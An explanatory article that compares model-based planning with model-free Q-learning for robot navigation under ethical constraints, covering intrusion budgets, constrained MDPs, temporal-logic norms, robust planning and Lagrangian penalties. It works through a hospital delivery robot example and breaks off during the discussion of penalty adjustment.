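# Model-free reinforcement learning versus model-based planning for ethically constrained robot navigation

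## How a robot navigates under ethical rules

Robot navigation is the task of getting a mobile robot from one place to another without a person steering it. Hospital delivery robots, guide robots in shops and self-driving cars all do some version of this. They move among people who don't want to be hit, have to jump aside, or have a machine in the room during a medical examination. An ethical constraint is a requirement on the robot's behaviour that protects these people and that the robot may not trade freely against speed.

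Engineers can make a robot respect such a constraint in two broad ways. In planning with a known model, a program uses a description of what each action does to compute the robot's behaviour before the robot moves. In model-free reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error, without such a description. The choice affects what anyone can promise about the robot beforehand and who bears the consequences of the mistakes it makes while learning.

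### The decision problem

Both approaches usually start from a Markov decision process (MDP). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, defines an MDP by five parts. The states describe the situations the robot can be in, including its position and perhaps its speed and whether someone is nearby. The actions are the moves available to it. The transition model gives the probability of each next state when the robot takes a given action in a given state. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step, such as −1, so that quick trips score best. The discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

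A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicines from the pharmacy to a nursing station. At a junction it can take a corridor 6 steps long or one 10 steps long. The short corridor runs past a private ward, and the robot has a 0.1 chance of straying inside on each trip, while the long corridor has no such risk. Each step carries a penalty of 1, without discounting. The hospital allows at most 0.05 expected intrusions per trip, or one in twenty trips on average. The robot strays at most once per trip, so the expected number of intrusions equals the probability of one. The short corridor is faster, but a robot that always took it would intrude twice as often as the rule allows.

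### Two ways to compute a policy

Value iteration is the standard way to plan with a known model. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. The program starts from any guess at these values, goes through all the states, and replaces each value by

V_new(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_old(s′) ]

where R is the reward, P the transition model, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: for each action, add the immediate reward to the average value of wherever the action may lead, and keep the best result. The program repeats this until the numbers settle. The policy then picks, in each state, the action that achieved the maximum.

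Gammelli and colleagues work through a simple deterministic example by hand, on a map of eight points with a cost for each link. The calculation works backward from the goal. After three steps it finds a route from start to goal with a total cost of 19, and after two more it finds a longer route with a total cost of 18. By then it has also found the best route from every other point. The work grows exponentially with the number of components in a state. If a state has n components with M possible values each, every sweep covers Mⁿ states. A robot's two position coordinates and heading, at 100 values each, make a million states, and adding a single pedestrian's two coordinates makes ten billion.

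Q-learning, a basic model-free method, needs no P. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each time the robot acts, it observes the reward r and the next state s′, and the program adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for an action is −10. The robot tries the action, receives a reward of −1, and lands in a state whose best entry is −5. Without discounting, this experience gives a target of −6, so with α = 0.5 the entry moves halfway, to −8. The transition probabilities affect the entry only through how often each next state occurs.

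The estimates converge to the right values as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state. Programmers often ensure this by having the robot pick a random action with some small probability. That may be harmless in a warehouse at night, but in the hospital the robot has to keep using the short corridor, including the ward, to learn what the corridor is like.

Both formulas maximise only reward and do not include the hospital's rule. An engineer must therefore either solve a constrained version of the problem, for which exact methods exist when the transition model is known, or add a penalty to the reward for breaking the rule.

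### Where the probabilities come from

The word "model" in "model-based" and "model-free" covers several different things. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by the kind of access they have to the environment. A program may be able to query any state in any order, or only the state the robot has just reached. Each query may return the probabilities of all possible outcomes, or a single sample of what happens next. Value iteration needs full probabilities for any state. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the present state, also needs to query at will but can work from samples. Q-learning can use samples in whatever order the robot's movement produces them. Full probabilities are typically the hardest to obtain, while a robot can collect samples simply by driving.

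In practice, a robotics team is in one of four situations, and the 0.1 in the hospital example has a different status in each.

When the team has a model, an engineer writes down 0.1 before the robot moves, based on the floor plan and the known drift of the robot's position estimate. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model allows "virtual jumping", which means the program can deduce what would happen in any state without putting the robot there. No patient meets a robot during the computation, but the result depends on the 0.1 being accurate.

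**The robot learns a model.** A learned-model method first estimates the transition probabilities from experience and then plans or trains with them. The simplest estimate, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) give in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, is the number of times an action in one state led to a given next state, divided by the number of times the robot took that action in that state. This estimate is unreliable when the counts are small. If the robot makes 20 trips through the short corridor, there is a 12% chance that it never strays, and the estimated risk is then zero. A planner using that estimate would send the robot past the ward every time. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this kind of error is worse than random noise, because optimisation favours actions that the model rates too highly. One remedy they describe is to plan against several models that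 all fit the data. A learned model can also generate artificial experience for Q-learning, which the algorithm Dyna-Q uses alongside real trips.

When only a simulator is available, the robot can learn by Q-learning inside it. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns a next state, often without exposing any probabilities. Q-learning is still model-free as an algorithm, but the policy it learns depends on a model, because whoever built the simulator decided how slippery the floor is, how wide the doorway is and how patients walk. If the simulated robot strays on 2% of trips and the real one on 10%, the trained policy will break the hospital's rule, just as a plan computed from the same wrong figure would.

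When the robot can learn only from real experience, the algorithm does not know the true transition probabilities (Georgiev and colleagues). The robot must continue from wherever its last action left it, unless someone carries it back to the start. Simulator errors cannot distort what it learns, but every intrusion in its training data happened to a real patient.

Usage in the literature does not follow this distinction. Moerland and colleagues class value iteration as model-based reinforcement learning because it stores a solution for every state, and they reserve "planning" for methods that solve for only a few states at a time. Georgiev and colleagues treat value iteration as planning. For ethical constraints, the origin of the probabilities matters more than how a program stores its answer, so value iteration with a given model belongs with planning.

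### What form the rule takes

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein keep the robot's task in the MDP and state the ethics as a separate test that a policy passes or fails. The robot then uses the best policy that passes. They give two reasons for not writing the ethics into the reward. Small changes to a reward function can cause large and unexpected changes in behaviour, and a single sum forces a conversion rate between things that may have none, such as time and dignity. They call the value lost by adding the test the price of morality, defined as the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the test and the value of the best policy with it. Makarova and Abbas (2025) make a similar separation in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The mission is to go quickly from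 A to B, and a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, prohibits certain ways of doing it.

The simplest test is a list of forbidden states. Svegliato and colleagues require that every action the policy chooses have zero probability of leading into one. In real corridors, that probability is rarely exactly zero. If every route past the ward carried even a small risk, no policy would satisfy this hard constraint, and the system would be what Svegliato and colleagues call unrealizable.

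A cost budget is more forgiving. Each violation incurs a cost, and the expected total over a trip must stay below a limit. An MDP with one or more such limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in sequential decisions, states the general form, in which a policy π is acceptable if

E[ Σ γᵗ · Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i

with a separate cost function Cᵢ and limit dᵢ for each concern. The hospital's rule is a budget of this kind, with a cost of 1 per intrusion, a limit of 0.05 and γ = 1. The choice of γ is not innocent. With γ = 0.99, an intrusion at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of an intrusion, and it is hard to think of a moral reason why it should.

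A budget limits the average number of intrusions, but people may care more about the chance that any intrusion happens at all. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out how the two relate. The probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.05 also guarantees that at most 5% of trips contain an intrusion. A 5% limit on the chance doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within a budget of 0.05. For example, a different robot might jam in a doorway on one trip in a hundred and cross the threshold ten times before it gets free. Its chance of intruding is 0.01, but its expected number of intrusions is 0.1, so it meets the limit and exceeds the budget. The right measure depends on the harm. It is the chance of an intrusion if the damage is done once the robot's camera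 has seen the patient, and the expected number if each entry wakes the patient again.

Limits on the chance of any violation are hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work approximates them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes tests on humanoid and aerial robots, does this with a constraint on an expected total. To keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state at or below δ on a trip of T + 1 states, it adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe state and subtracts δ/(T + 1) for each safe one, so the total is the number of unsafe states minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe states, and therefore the chance of reaching one, at or below δ. With discounting, the chance can exceed δ by an amount that vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The constraint is still stricter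 than the limit on the chance, so it can rule out policies that the limit would allow.

Wachi and colleagues also cover limits that must hold with probability one at every step but whose threshold can change from step to step. Such limits suit a rule like slowing down near pedestrians, where the permitted speed changes over time.

Some rules concern the order of events and can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, give the example that if the robot visits region 1, it must eventually visit region 2 as well. A hospital might want a robot that has entered an isolation room to pass the disinfection point before it goes anywhere else. Whether the robot is complying depends on where it has been as well as where it is.

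None of these forms specifies what the robot should do when it cannot comply. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) starts from that case. A rulebook ranks rules by importance and lets the robot break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, so no problem is treated as infeasible. Our robot could then enter the ward if it would otherwise run into someone on crutches. The ranking can be partial, so designers do not have to settle every priority, but the rulebook then does not determine which rule the robot should break when two unranked rules conflict.

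### Where ethics goes beyond safety

Much of this mathematics comes from safety research and applies unchanged to ethical rules. An algorithm that keeps a robot out of certain states works the same way whether those states are stairwells, where it could fall, or bedrooms, where it could invade someone's privacy. Many rules concern both safety and ethics, such as slowing down near a school, which prevents injuries and is also what a decent driver does.

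The overlap with physical safety is only partial. The delivery robot hurts nobody when it enters the private ward, so it would not violate a purely physical safety standard. Svegliato and colleagues mention an elder care robot that ought to adapt its help to avoid loss of dignity as well as injury. In their driving example, they distinguish hazardous states, in which the car exceeds the speed limit, from inconsiderate ones, in which it drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Rules about courtesy and privacy fit the existing forms quite easily once someone has decided which states count as rude or intrusive.

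A limit on total harm captures fairness less well, because it doesn't restrict how the harm is distributed. Brandão and colleagues cite findings that pedestrian detectors miss children considerably more often than adults. A vehicle using such a detector could stay within a limit on expected collisions while children bore most of the risk. A separate limit for each group would address that, at least if the designers know the groups and can measure the risk to each.

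Robots also distribute benefits. Brandão and colleagues imagine a rescue drone in Oxford that searches the dense area around its base and finds many people, but mostly students in their twenties, who could probably have waited longer than the elderly residents further out. In a hospital, they suggest, a fairness rule might require a service robot to serve a certain number of times more high-priority patients than low-priority ones, or to give men and women equal attention.

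Some ethical rules govern the mix of people a robot meets along its path. Whether the next visit makes that mix fairer depends on everyone the robot has met so far, so the robot can't decide what to do from its position alone, as it can when a rule only forbids entering a room. Value iteration over positions therefore does not apply. A planner can add a running tally of the people met to the state, but Brandão and colleagues note that such methods scale badly as the state grows.

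## What planning with a known model can guarantee

With a known transition model, a program can find the fastest policy that stays within the hospital's limit of 0.05 intrusions per trip, and can prove that no permitted policy is faster. Value iteration won't find this policy because it picks the best action for each state separately, while under a limit the risk the robot may take at one door depends on the risks it takes at all the others. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) attributes the failure to the state not including how much of the limit the robot has already used. As a result, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point, as there always is without a limit.

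### A budget as one more linear constraint

The standard method chooses the whole policy at once. Its variables are the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s over a trip, with later times counting for less if there is discounting. The program solves

maximise Σ R(s, a) · μ(s, a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a) for every state s′

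and μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

where p₀(s′) is the probability that a trip starts in s′. The second line is bookkeeping: the robot must act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Every line is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, which makes this a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly and in time polynomial in its size. A cost budget fits in without changing that. If C(s, a) is the expected number of intrusions when the robot takes action a in state s, the budget is

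Σ C(s, a) · μ(s, a) ≤ d

*Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) gives this formulation, following Altman's 1999 textbook. The solution defines a policy in which the robot, in state s, takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in s.

In the hospital example, the robot's only real choice is which corridor to take at the junction. Let x and y be the expected number of times per trip that it takes the short and the long corridor. Each trip passes the junction once, so x + y = 1. The average trip lasts 6x + 10y steps and causes 0.1x intrusions. The budget requires 0.1x ≤ 0.05, so x can be at most 0.5, and the best policy takes each corridor half the time. The average trip then lasts 8 steps and causes exactly 0.05 intrusions. Under a hard ban, 0.1x must be zero, so the robot always takes the long corridor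 and every trip lasts 10 steps.

Between those two cases, every extra 0.01 of budget saves 0.4 steps, so avoiding one intrusion takes 40 extra steps. Linear programming software reports this exchange rate along with the solution, which may help the hospital see what its limit implies. Because the rate is constant, a penalty is a poor substitute for the budget here. If the penalty per intrusion is less than 40 steps' worth of reward, the optimal policy always takes the short corridor, and if it is more, the optimal policy always takes the long one. At exactly 40, every mixture scores the same, so no penalty singles out the half-and-half policy.

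### Leaving an intrusion to chance

The best policy within the budget has the robot choose at random at the junction. The budget is the only reason for this randomness, since an MDP without one always has a best policy that is deterministic. A robot with a single budget needs to randomise in at most one state, however large the building. This follows from a counting argument that *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses for a related problem with one extra constraint. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Here the constraints are the budget and one bookkeeping equation for each state the robot visits. Each of those states uses at least one action, so at most one can use two. In the driving simulations of Svegliato and colleagues, a car with one tolerance for neglected duties varied its speed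 at random only on the first road.

Choosing at random in even one place may be objectionable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that flipping a coin may be inappropriate when a policy selects a patient's treatment, and calls random policies in some cases "clearly undesirable or even unethical". The guarantee also holds only on average over the coin flip. When the robot leaves the pharmacy, its expected number of intrusions is 0.05. If the coin then comes up "short", the robot still makes the trip, even though the expected number for that trip is now 0.1, twice the limit.

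Many people accept chance in moral decisions. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) put students in groups of four and had one member choose whether to cancel the earnings of one other member or of the remaining two. The decider could also leave the choice to an even random draw. With real money at stake, 46% of the 50 deciders chose the draw and 48% cancelled the one person's earnings. Half of a separate group of 72 students rated the decider who used the draw as the most moral of the three. But somebody had to lose in that experiment, and a draw gives everyone with a claim a chance. The delivery robot can avoid the harm altogether by taking four more steps, and its coin flip is between protecting a patient's privacy and saving time.

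The objection seems to be more to the intrusion budget than to the coin. A robot that strictly alternated between the corridors would also intrude about 50 times in 1,000 trips, though its route would not be random. *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (Thoma, 2021) discusses how risky choices by machines look different from an aggregate point of view, which the hospital's manager has and the patient in the ward does not. The coin also spreads the risk across the day, whereas if the robot used the short corridor only in the mornings, morning patients would bear all of it.

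Better information would help more than either. Suppose the ward is empty on half of all trips and the robot can tell from the junction whether it is. The robot could then take the short corridor only when the ward is empty, which would average the same 8 steps and disturb nobody.

If a hospital insists on a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, the robot is slower and the policy is harder to compute. In the example, the robot has to take the long corridor on every trip. Rounding the mixture to the more frequent action can exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.06, the robot would take the short corridor on 60% of trips, and rounding that up to all trips gives 0.1 intrusions. Finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning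 in Polynomial Time* proves that a program can still get as close to the best policy as the designer likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

### Ethics as a test on policies

Svegliato and colleagues use the occupancy program to find the best policy that passes an ethical test. The task's MDP is the decision-making model. The test combines an ethical context, which holds the moral information, such as a list of forbidden states, with a moral principle, ρ. The principle is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

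They give three principles, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory. Divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a divine entity forbids it, becomes the rule about forbidden states:

P(f | s, π(s)) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f

In the linear program, this sets μ(s, a) to zero for any action that could lead into a forbidden state.

For prima facie duties, a theory in which several duties bind us and can conflict, neglecting duty δ in state s incurs a penalty φ(δ, s). A policy passes if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance τ:

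Σ p₀(s) · J(s) ≤ τ, where J(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [ Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′) ]

The inner sum runs over the duties neglected in s′. With a single duty to stay out of the ward, a penalty of 1 and τ = 0.05, this is the hospital's budget. The translation is inexact when γ is below 1, because the occupancy measure is discounted but J is not. With γ = 0.99, a policy whose violations all came at step 100 could pass the program's test with an expected penalty about 2.7 times the tolerance. Setting γ to 1, as in the hospital, removes the problem when every trip is sure to end.

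The third principle represents virtue ethics and uses recorded trajectories of exemplars, people who behave well. A policy passes if its action in every state is one that some exemplar took in that state. The hospital could record its porters, but the recordings must cover more than their usual routes, because a robot that drifted to a spot where no porter had stood would have no permitted action.

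All three conditions are linear in μ, so the problem stays a linear program. Svegliato and colleagues expect that utilitarian or Kantian principles may need non-linear constraints, which general solvers handle less reliably.

If workmen close the long corridor, the hospital's system stops being realizable because the only route left causes 0.1 intrusions per trip. The solver reports this before the robot moves, and the developers must then change the task or, if that is safe, the ethical context. An ethical governor can't give this warning because it checks each proposed action only as it comes up, so it may let the robot into a corridor where every later move is bad.

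In symbols, the price of morality is

ψ = max over s of | V_moral(s) − V_free(s) |

where V_moral and V_free are the best values with and without the test. Measured at the junction, it is 2 steps under the budget and 4 under the ban. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, explain that they preferred the maximum to a mean or median because it is conservative and doesn't hide a badly affected state. Under a budget, though, the figure depends on where trips begin. Suppose half of the robot's trips started in a wing with no private ward. It could then take the short corridor on every trip from the pharmacy and still average 0.05 intrusions overall. The price at the junction would be zero, and the patients in the ward would face twice the risk per pharmacy trip.

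### Rules about the order of events

A planner can also guarantee rules in LTL, once it has a way to remember the relevant part of the past. The hospital's rule about disinfecting after a visit to an isolation room, for example, becomes:

always (isolation → (not other room, until disinfection))

Software turns such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events happen. The automaton here needs only three states and starts in "clear". When the robot enters the isolation room, the automaton moves to "must disinfect". If the robot goes to the disinfection point next, the automaton returns to "clear". If the robot enters any other room instead, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there.

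The planner then builds a product of the map and the automaton. Each state of the product pairs a position with an automaton state, such as (corridor 4, must disinfect), so a map with 1,000 positions and an automaton with three states produce 3,000 product states. Each move changes the position with the probabilities of the original model, and the automaton's state updates deterministically. The planner can now choose different actions at the same position depending on what happened earlier.

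LTL formulas describe endless sequences, so the automaton also needs a condition for long-run success. The usual type, a Rabin automaton, lists states the run may visit only finitely often and others it must visit infinitely often. In the example, "broken" is on the first list and "clear" is on the second, so a robot that waits in the corridor for ever without disinfecting also fails. The planner looks for regions of the product where the robot can stay for ever and meet this condition, then uses a linear program to find the policy most likely to reach one.

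This method works badly when success is impossible. If two rules conflict, every policy has probability zero of obeying both, so the method ranks a terrible policy equal to a good one. The same happens without a conflict if every route past the ward carries a small risk of breaking a rule and the robot makes deliveries forever, because it will eventually break one.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) let the robot suspend a norm for a time step. The norm's automaton then stays in its current state, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner combines the map and all the automata into one product, adds a choice between keeping and suspending each norm, and minimises the discounted total penalty among policies that satisfy the remaining requirements.

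Their simulated example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, not interrupting people who are talking has 5, avoiding damage to itself has 200 and preventing injury to people has 40,000. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, for a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The interruption carries an average penalty of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Together these are less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warns the person and leaves the glass.

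That choice depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.995, a floor left dirty forever would carry a penalty of 200 instead of 100, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass without saying anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether violations should count as less wrong the later they occur. Svegliato and colleagues also object to the weights, arguing that a scheme built on them can't guarantee ethical behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz put norms ahead of any separate task reward, but a violation of one norm can still be traded against a violation of another. With these weights, damaging the robot for certain is as bad as a 0.5% chance of injuring someone.

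### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees are about the model. Svegliato and colleagues say this in their ethics statement, and Kasenberg and Scheutz assume complete knowledge of the transition probabilities but note that such knowledge is rare in practice.

Suppose the engineer in the hospital writes down a 0.04 chance of straying instead of the true 0.1. The planner finds that the short corridor is within the budget and sends the robot there on every trip. The solver's proof is correct for the model, and the real robot intrudes twice as often as the rule allows. For other estimates, with the true chance always 0.1, the results are:

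| Chance of straying in the model | Trips by the short corridor | Real intrusions per trip | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.08 | 62.5% | 0.0625 | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.025 | 9 |

Underestimating the risk harms patients, while overestimating it only wastes time. A small error is enough to produce the result in the first row. If the risk is the same at each of the corridor's six steps, the true risk is about 1.7% per step and the engineer's estimate is about 0.7%. It is easy to be wrong by one percentage point per step when the estimate comes from a few test drives on a dry floor.

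A ban on forbidden states depends only on which transitions are possible, so the robot stays out of the short corridor whether the engineer sets the probability of drift at 0.04 or 0.1. The ban fails when the engineer leaves a transition out. If the model has no drift, the short corridor passes the test because the predicted probability of entering a forbidden state is zero, and the robot goes past the ward on every trip.

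### Planning for the worst model in a set

The usual reply is to plan with a set of models instead of one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey this approach, which treats planning as a game. The planner picks an action, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the worst transition probabilities in the set, and the planner maximises the value that remains. Value iteration needs one extra step:

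V_new(s) = max over a of min over P of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_old(s′) ]

Model-checking programs such as PRISM and Storm implement such methods. If the true model is in the set, the robot will perform at least as well as calculated. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) offers this lower bound as protection for planners that use an estimated model.

In the hospital example, the engineer might specify only that the chance of straying lies between 0.04 and 0.12. Planning for the worst case, 0.12, allows the robot to take the short corridor on 0.05/0.12, or about 42%, of trips. The average trip then takes 8.33 steps, a third of a step more than with perfect knowledge, and the real robot causes about 0.042 intrusions per trip. If the true chance were 0.15, outside the interval, the same policy would cause 0.0625 intrusions per trip and exceed the budget. A wider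 interval allows for more error in the estimate but makes the average trip longer. With an upper end of 0.5, the robot could take the short corridor on only one trip in ten.

The standard method needs the set of possible models to be rectangular, which means that the transition probabilities for one state and action can vary independently of those for another. This can be too pessimistic. For example, a robot might always pull to the same side, without anyone knowing which. Pulling left endangers a ward on the left of one corridor, and pulling right endangers a ward on the right of another. Only one of these can happen, but a rectangular set also includes a model in which both do. Without the assumption, the calculation is NP-hard in general, even with no ethical constraint.

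Robust planning with a budget is even harder because reward and cost can have different worst models. The worst model for speed may be one in which the floor slows the robot down, while the worst for intrusions may be one in which the robot slides. The linear program, which uses a single occupancy measure for both reward and cost, then no longer works. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) presented what it called the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for this problem. An erratum now at the head of the paper withdraws the result because one step of the proof is false. Kitamura and co-workers showed in 2026 that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even with rectangular sets. The hospital calculation avoids this difficulty only because the highest chance of straying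 is the worst case for every policy.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, get around this difficulty by accepting a weaker guarantee on reward. They show that the best robust policy may have to depend on how much of the budget is left, so they add the remaining budget to the state. Their algorithm then works backwards from the end of the trip, much like value iteration. The resulting policy satisfies the worst-case budget up to a small error, and it earns about as much reward as any policy that stays within the limit on every possible trip, not just on average.

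In the hospital, a single intrusion exceeds a limit of 0.05, so only the long corridor meets that stricter standard, and the guarantee on speed is no better than under a hard ban. Even this guarantee depends on how the engineer describes the uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty sets Ganguly and Ghosh consider allow a little probability to shift to any state, including the ward, and under those sets no corridor is safe on every trip.

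### Large maps and uncertain positions

An exact guarantee also requires a model small enough to solve. The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, so if the robot had five actions, a map with one pedestrian and ten billion states would need fifty billion variables. Suilen and colleagues note that engineers often can't even build the full model at that size. Engineers can instead estimate its probabilities from samples, but the estimates may contain statistical error.

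Each ethical rule written in LTL multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, so ten rules with three automaton states each produce 59,049 copies of the map. For those ten rules, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method would also need 1,024 versions of each ordinary action, one for each combination of kept and suspended norms. Nashed and colleagues extend the scheme to principles that compare how the robot's choices affect different people, and find that the computation needed to generate the constraints can grow exponentially with the number of people considered. Approximation could reduce this computation, but they ask when it is acceptable to approximate an ethical framework meant to prevent corner-cutting.

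So far the robot has always known where it is. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes partially observable MDPs, which model robots whose sensors are too imprecise or unreliable to identify their location. Such a robot must act on a belief, a probability for each place it might be. Suppose it is 90% likely to be in the corridor and 10% likely to be just inside the ward. Turning left would take it out of the ward if it is inside and into the ward if it isn't, and it must choose one action for both cases. The planner must find a good action for every belief the robot might hold. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) notes that optimal planning of this kind is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

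Engineers often avoid this by treating position error as part of the robot's motion. In the hospital example, the 0.1 chance of straying already includes drift in the robot's position estimate. This keeps the linear program small, but the 0.1 is accurate only while the sensors work as well as they did when it was measured.

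## What model-free learning can guarantee

Q-learning also comes with a guarantee, although the robot has no transition model. With probability 1, its estimates converge to the values that a planner would compute from the true model. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives the conditions. The MDP must be finite, the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate α for each entry must shrink at a suitable pace:

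Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

Both sums run over the visits to that entry. The first condition lets later experience correct any early error, however large, and the second makes random fluctuations shrink to zero. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both. A constant α of 0.5 fails the second, because the latest trip always makes up half the estimate. If each intrusion carries a penalty of 30, the short corridor has an average return of −9, which is better than the long corridor's −10. But an entry that has correctly reached −9 drops to −22.5 after a single trip with an intrusion, and the robot switches to the worse corridor.

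*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that the conditions depend on each other, since an entry's sum grows only when the robot visits that entry. If the robot stops trying an action, any error in that action's entry remains.

The theorem doesn't bound the error after a finite number of trips, but other results do under further assumptions. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) proves that a version of Q-learning for average reward needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, to get its expected error below ε. The constant of proportionality depends on properties of the environment that a robot without a model doesn't know.

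Convergence also doesn't limit violations during learning. For convergence to be guaranteed, the robot must take the short corridor infinitely often, so the number of intrusions grows without limit. This may be tolerable under an intrusion budget. Once the robot has learned to prefer the long corridor, picking at random on one trip in ten sends it past the ward on 5% of trips and causes 0.005 intrusions per trip, a tenth of the budget. The robot can also explore less over time. If it tries the short corridor on trip n with probability 1/n, exploration causes about 0.75 intrusions in the first 1,000 trips and about 0.98 in the first 10,000. Even that is too many under a hard ban. An engineer could remove the forbidden actions beforehand, but would need to know where they lead.

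### A penalty is not a budget

Q-learning maximises a single number, so the hospital's limit has to enter as a penalty λ for each intrusion. The two entries at the junction then converge to

Q(short) = −6 − 0.1λ and Q(long) = −10

The two entries are equal at λ = 40, the exchange rate from the linear program. As in planning, any other penalty makes the robot take the same corridor on every trip. At exactly 40, the remaining noise in the estimates determines the route. Finding this value requires the 0.1 chance of straying, which is not available to the learner. If the true chance were 0.08, the entries would be equal at 50.

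The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each shape a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, so a player who knows this has no reason to mix evenly. But an even mix is the only strategy that the opponent can't exploit by changing theirs. Likewise, the half-and-half policy in the hospital is the only one that gives nobody a reason to move the penalty away from 40.

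*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a patrol problem with the same defect. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. A weighted reward could instead give the robot 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the robot earns most by shuttling between the base and the regions, so it spends only half its time in the regions, which together need two thirds. If w is above 1, it earns most by staying in one region forever. If w is 1, every policy earns the same. Giving the two regions different weights makes the robot neglect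 one of them.

### Adjusting the penalty during learning

The Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method, changes the penalty as the robot learns. After each round of trips, the program compares the average number of intrusions per trip, Ĉ, with the budget d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĉ − d))

The penalty rises when there are too many intrusions and falls when there are too few, with a step size η. The program needs only a count of intrusions, not transition probabilities.

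Suppose each round lasts 100 trips, η is 120, and λ starts at 0. Suppose also that the robot learns the best policy for the current penalty in every round, and that intrusions occur exactly as often as expected. The robot begins with the short corridor, where it causes 0.1 intrusions per trip. This is 0.05 too many, so λ rises by 6 each round. After seven rounds λ is 42 and the robot changes to the long corridor. It causes no intrusions there, so λ falls back to 36 and the robot returns to the short corridor. It then keeps alternating between the two corridors, switching every round.

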